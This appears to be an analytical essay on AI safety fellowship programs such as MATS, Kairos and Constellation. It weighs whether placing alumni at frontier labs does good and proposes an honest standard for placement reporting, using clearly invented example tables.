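In the most sweeping criticism, a commenter on Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. The commenter wasn't sure whether the labs' founding should count as an effect of fieldbuilding, but if it does, fieldbuilding has probably been very harmful overall.

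Habryka called that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who defines the costs broadly enough to include the labs must define the benefits just as broadly. These include a community that people around the world now consult about AI, with a public record of worrying about it for a long time and for unselfish reasons. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

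Asya Bergal, commenting as abergal, agreed with Habryka's reasoning and was more confident that the overall effect was good. Bergal thought AI might have arrived somewhat later without the movement, but didn't think the delay would have given society much more useful time to prepare. People would have faced the same dangers and understood them less. Bergal also expected future programs to speed AI up much less than past ones, because so many people and so much money are now going into AI for other reasons.

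The last point is the most useful for a funder today. Someone who recruited a founder for one of the first AI labs could have had an enormous effect, but one more engineer makes less difference to an industry that already has thousands. This supports a high break-even ratio for ordinary recruits, but not for a future alumnus who founds an important new lab or makes a discovery that others would have missed for years.

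Bergal, whose job is to fund such programs, thinks more broadly that the movement has done more good than harm, but acknowledges that this is a personal best guess. Bergal takes into account serious failures, including the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Bergal also suggests that skeptics should judge each program separately, since a person can object to some and support others.

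Habryka similarly expects some kinds of fieldbuilding to be very good and others very bad. His short test is to look at the incentives people will face afterwards. By this test, a program does badly if it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and well if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He warned that no single sentence could capture his whole view.

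The test is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on people's intentions, which are hard to measure and can change after a few years in a job. An evaluator could make a rough start with only a list of employers. But the test probably puts an Anthropic interpretability researcher in the same group as someone on the pretraining team, although one may do much more good than the other. It could also overrate independent organizations, since a nonprofit that hopes for contracts or model access from a lab has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

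### What the two sides disagree about

Much of this dispute is about facts that neither side has established, such as how much safety work speeds labs up. Labs could provide evidence by disclosing how often a shortage of safety staff, rather than of computing power or engineers, has delayed a release, and how much of their safety research ends up in products. If such shortages rarely delay releases, the two-input objection is much weaker.

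Another question is whether methods that work on current models will work on much more capable ones. Researchers can test this gradually by checking whether a method developed on one generation of models still works on the next. Habryka and the defender of reinforcement learning environments would value the same alumnus differently mainly because they expect different results.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether insiders change what labs do. A few documented cases of a safety team stopping or changing a release against the company's commercial interest would support sending people to labs, while a record of researchers who objected, lost the argument and left would support the critics.

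People disagree about whether governments could stop or greatly slow the race to build human-level AI. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone will have to build it, because the commercial pressure is too strong for a complete halt to work. The closest precedent for a halt he could think of was human cloning, which was never nearly as profitable. If he is right, it matters a great deal who works on safety at the companies that build human-level AI. If a halt is possible, the same people might do more good in government or advocacy, and a lab safety team that reassures the public could make the halt less likely.

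## How programs can steer alumni and report where they go

Fellowship directors influence where alumni go whenever they admit a cohort, choose mentors or introduce a fellow to an employer. They can make these choices without first settling the dispute over labs. Most know little about how much the choices matter, though several already have the records they would need to find out.

### Whom to admit

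A program that wants fewer alumni in capabilities work can give more weight to applicants' concern about AI risk. If it wants fewer alumni at labs in any role, it can admit more people from policy and government, such as former diplomats, who have few skills that a pretraining team could use.

According to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS's ideal applicant in 2023 had technical research experience and a strong wish to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. But by summer 2026, the score that decided who advanced in its largest track depended mostly on research and technical skills.

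Nobody has shown that screening for motivation keeps alumni out of capabilities work. MATS could check by comparing the applications of alumni who now do capabilities work with those of alumni in safety jobs. It probably has a few dozen alumni in capabilities roles, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. Even a clear result might not hold for later applicants, because they would learn which answers get people in.

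Admissions also affect the people a program turns away, many of whom could presumably get jobs at AI companies. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that every program should at least send a letter that points people to other ways into the field, and supplies two templates. Sending such a letter takes almost no effort. To learn whether it works, a program could send it to a random half of its rejected applicants and look up what both halves are doing a year later. Unlike a lottery for places, this experiment wouldn't deprive anyone of a fellowship.

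### Mentors and topics

A program's choice of mentors probably affects where its alumni go more than anything else it controls, since employers prefer people whose work they have seen. If MATS gave its lab mentors fewer fellows, it would probably send fewer alumni to labs. But it would lose some experienced supervisors, and applicants determined to join a lab might choose the labs' own fellowships instead.

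MATS could estimate how a mentor's affiliation affects where fellows end up by comparing fellows of lab mentors with fellows of independent mentors. A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, because people who already want to work at a lab are more likely to seek out a lab mentor. A fairer comparison would include only fellows whom both a lab mentor and an independent mentor had wanted to take.

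A project's topic also affects which employers will want the fellow. In MATS's OpenAI stream, one fellow might test defenses against people who open throwaway accounts to misuse a model. That experience is most useful to a company with millions of users. Another might study how AI could concentrate power, which a think tank would value at least as much as an AI company would.

Garg's December 2026 analysis of fellowship projects includes mechanistic interpretability among its themes, but projects are an imperfect measure of what fellows learn. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for spring and AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition had 27, so counting them equally would mostly reflect SPAR, where people work part-time. A project can also belong to several themes. SPAR tagged one project, on detecting deception from a model's internal signals, as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.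 Another looked for regulatory precedents for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar molecules, which prepares someone for biosecurity policy rather than for building models.

MATS now offers seven tracks, including biosecurity, systems security, and strategy and forecasting. To find out what fellows as a whole are training for, an analyst would need to weight each project by the number of people on it and the hours they work.

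Programs can also influence a project after it starts. In 2023, MATS required each fellow, a month into the in-person phase, to submit a plan that named the danger the project addressed and explained how the work would reduce it. A program could also ask who is likely to use the results and whether the results would also help make models more powerful. The answers wouldn't stop anyone from doing capabilities work, but a fellow with doubts would have a chance to raise them before finishing the project.

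### Career advice and introductions

A fellow who is unsure about joining a lab may hesitate to tell a mentor who could offer them a job there. MATS hired support staff in winter 2022–23 partly so fellows could discuss problems with someone who wasn't evaluating them. It also tried to house fellows from different streams together, which exposed them to people who disagreed with their mentors.

The university group organizer who defended Kairos praised its advice about working at labs, but this praise doesn't show that the advice changed anyone's mind. Programs could ask fellows on the first and last days where they would prefer to work, then compare the answers with the jobs those fellows hold a year later. Programs should publish the results even if the advice seems to have had no effect. A program that depends on lab mentors and names labs in its advertisements has some reason not to discourage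 fellows from working there.

Introductions may change more careers than advice does. Kairos and Constellation complain that the field matches people to jobs through personal networks and ad hoc referrals, and so regularly misses promising candidates. A program could offset the labs' advantage in mentors by inviting nonprofits and government offices to meet fellows before the labs make offers, or by paying for fellows to visit those organizations.

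Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already learned about AI safety to start working on it full time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Kairos gives no figures to support its view of the workshops, and people who spend several days discussing a career change may already be about to make one.

### Support after the program

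Fellows who run out of money may have to take the first job they are offered. Extensions give them more time, and the MATS Residency can support them for up to two years. The Residency has three tracks: Bridge, which includes help finding a job; Anchor, for long independent projects; and Incubation, for people who may start an organization. Larkin lists its pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year, so researchers can stay outside the labs without living on a student's income. But the Residency takes at most 30 people a year, fewer than a single MATS cohort, and many of them will have to find an employer when it ends.

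Programs rarely discuss what happens if an alumnus takes a lab job and later comes to believe the work is harmful. A reader of Kairos's funding announcement wanted a robust program to encourage such people to leave, and doubted that the field had a good record of this. Leaving is hard for someone who would lose a high salary, unvested shares and perhaps a work visa. A program could offer confidential advice, introductions to other employers and a grant to cover the time between jobs. The Residency already offers visa support, but a researcher who earned $400,000 at a lab would still take a large pay cut.

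Even people who want alumni to join labs have a reason to support this, because sending someone to a lab is less risky if they can afford to leave when the company ignores its safety team. To judge such a program, a funder would need to know how many alumni had left labs and what they did next, which a snapshot of current jobs can't show.

### Too many researchers?

Some critics think the programs' main mistake is training so many researchers. Clay wrote in 2025 that he knew of only three programs, out of more than 20 full-time ones, for people who didn't want to do research. Competition for places is so strong that someone better at research than 94% of people might not get in anywhere, even though they might be better than 99% at advocacy or government work. Those who do get in have an advantage when they apply for management jobs, because employers see a research fellowship as proof of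 commitment.

One reader with long hiring experience disagreed with the last point, and would hire a researcher with no management training over a manager with no technical training. This reader thought the researcher could learn to manage people adequately, while the manager would struggle to learn enough about the research to set good priorities.

Kairos and Constellation made a similar criticism in April 2026, after talking to about 30 leaders of organizations over six months. They consider generalists, such as program managers, founders, recruiters and chiefs of staff, one of the field's largest gaps. They report that an advertisement for a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a generalist may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the core requirements. They also point out that about 20 fellowships train researchers and only about seven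 train anyone else.

The number of fellowships is weak evidence of a gap. The two organizations that reported the gap estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, roughly the same ratio as among the fellows training in 2026. Their hiring reports are more persuasive, although they are anecdotal and the organizations were launching a program to fill the gap.

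Employers' hiring standards may explain part of the shortage. Kairos and Constellation think organizations can hire lawyers and accountants from outside the field, but a program manager needs to know AI safety well enough to notice opportunities others would miss. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* saw the preference for insiders as tribalism and accused the field of ignoring what established industries know about running research teams. If the commenter is right, employers could fill many of these jobs without new fellowships.

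The shortage also affects how many researchers go to labs. Nonprofits can't hire more researchers without people to manage the work, and founders create new jobs. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd partly blames funders, arguing that they promote grants for individuals more than grants for new organizations and have sometimes deliberately slowed young organizations' growth. Frontier AI companies, meanwhile, grew two- to threefold a year. But labs also need recruiters and program managers, so a program for generalists could end up supplying labs too.

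### Programs for founders and managers

Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from June 15 to August 28, 2026. Residents designed and ran their own projects, with a budget and advice from people at organizations such as Redwood and METR. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's work. Some residents served as chiefs of staff at new organizations, and others supported university groups. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton started a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

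Two more programs had come out of the residency by November, according to Larkin. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. These are good early results for 27 people, but they don't show how many residents found jobs. The organizers hope to place most of those who want a job at "impactful organizations" within 12 months, so nobody can fully judge the first cohort until August 2027. The organizers should then report how many residents weren't looking for a job and whether labs counted as impactful organizations.

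MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders to its ten-week autumn 2026 program, which was scheduled to end on December 4 (MATS, 2026). For winter 2027, the track lasts 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, fellows build and launch something new with weekly guidance from people who have done the same. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists mentors including Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact and Rosie Campbell of Eleos, neither of which is a frontier lab. If mentors influence where fellows go, this track should send fewer people to labs than MATS's research tracks do.

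Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. The field already has several incubators, but Kairos thinks non-technical projects whose founders know AI safety well get too little support. It intends to make new nonprofits easier to run and to help their founders with strategy.

SPAR now offers beginners part-time projects in communications, fieldbuilding and organizational work, according to *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*. In London, Gen Stream is trying out a program for early-career generalists, but warns applicants that a cohort may not go ahead if too few suitable people apply.

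### Could Talent Commons track alumni?

Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants. Several American fieldbuilding organizations are piloting it. Employers and programs will use it to find candidates. Candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it and opt out at any time. Kairos hopes it will later support joint applications to several programs and a system for tracking their impact.

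A shared database could prevent double counting, because someone who did three fellowships would have one profile. People could update their own job information. Since the database includes applicants as well as participants, an evaluator might be able to compare fellows with people who narrowly missed a place.

Letting alumni opt out is good for them but makes the data less complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alumni do capabilities work. If half of them opt out, along with a tenth of the other 900, the database will contain 50 capabilities workers among 860 people, or 6% instead of 10%. Someone who has stopped looking for safety jobs may also leave an old profile unchanged, which would also make the share doing capabilities work look too low.

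Kairos could reduce the problem by having each program report its total number of participants, including those who opted out. The statistics would count people who opted out only as unknowns, without names or jobs. Kairos should also ask participants separately for permission to use their profiles in evaluations, since some may want to hear from employers but not be studied. Without these steps, Talent Commons would be a poor source of placement data, though still useful for recruiting.

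### A usable placement report

Current advertisements show why programs need a common standard. In June 2026, MATS (2026) was still advertising its 80% figure for alumni who graduated before 2025. By the autumn, it was giving applicants a figure of 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. Both figures could be correct because they cover different groups. For example, they would be if a third of the larger group graduated in 2025 and 65% of that third worked in the field.

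Constellation reports in one version of its Astra advertisement that over 80% of the first cohort work full time in AI safety roles. In another version, it says that over 80% moved to "top AI safety organizations", and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among them. A job on a pretraining team at one of these labs would count under the second wording but should not count under the first.

In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay suggested checking how many alumni remain in the field after one, two and three years, and which fellowships supply particular labs. A report that answered both questions would follow these rules:

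- Include everyone who took part, whether or not they answered a survey.
- Record what each person was doing one, two and three years after the main program ended, even if they had an extension.
- Record employer, team and main task separately.
- Show people whose work is unknown in their own row.
- State how many people did other fellowships, and count each person once in any total that combines programs.

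The table shows such a report for an invented cohort of 100.

| Situation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety team | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Lab team that trains models | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Other lab team | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent safety work | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Further training | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Outside the field | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Unknown | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

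If 22 of the 100 had also done another fellowship, they would still belong in this table, but a funder who combines it with the other programs' reports should count them only once.

After one year, independent organizations employ 30 alumni and labs employ 20. Two years later, independent organizations employ 31 and labs employ 30. The first-year figures alone would understate how many alumni eventually go to labs, because many were still in training then.

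The report should also break down the lab jobs. These are the 30 people at labs after three years:

| Employer | Team | Main task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Alignment | Safety research | 8 |
| Lab A | Alignment | Making a commercial model more useful | 2 |
| Lab A | Pretraining | Training more powerful models | 4 |
| Lab A | Pretraining | Filtering dangerous information out of training data | 1 |
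| Lab B | Interpretability | Safety research | 4 |
| Lab B | Safeguards | Preventing misuse | 5 |
| Lab B | Reinforcement learning | Training more powerful models | 2 |
| Lab B | Policy and security | Advising on regulation or protecting systems | 4 |

Seven people do capabilities work if they are classified by team, and eight if they are classified by task. The counts differ because two members of an alignment team mainly improve a product and one member of a pretraining team mainly makes the model safer. If everyone in the unknown row also did capabilities work at a lab, the total would be 25. A critic and a supporter would start from the same numbers, even if they disagreed about how many of the unknowns to include.

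A real program shouldn't publish rows this small, since colleagues could easily identify the one person who filters training data. It could combine several cohorts, or merge small rows and let an outside evaluator check the originals.

The same cohort could also produce a much more impressive advertisement. After one year, 44 of the 100 have safety jobs, either on lab safety teams or at independent organizations. The program could raise that figure in three steps without inventing a single job:

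| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only safety jobs, out of everyone | 44 ÷ 100 | 44% |
| Leave out the 12 unknowns | 44 ÷ 88 | 50% |
| Also count the six people in other lab jobs | 50 ÷ 88 | 57% |
| Also count 20 people in safety fellowships or degrees | 70 ÷ 88 | 80% |

The program could then advertise "80% in AI safety", and three people who train more powerful models would be among its successes.
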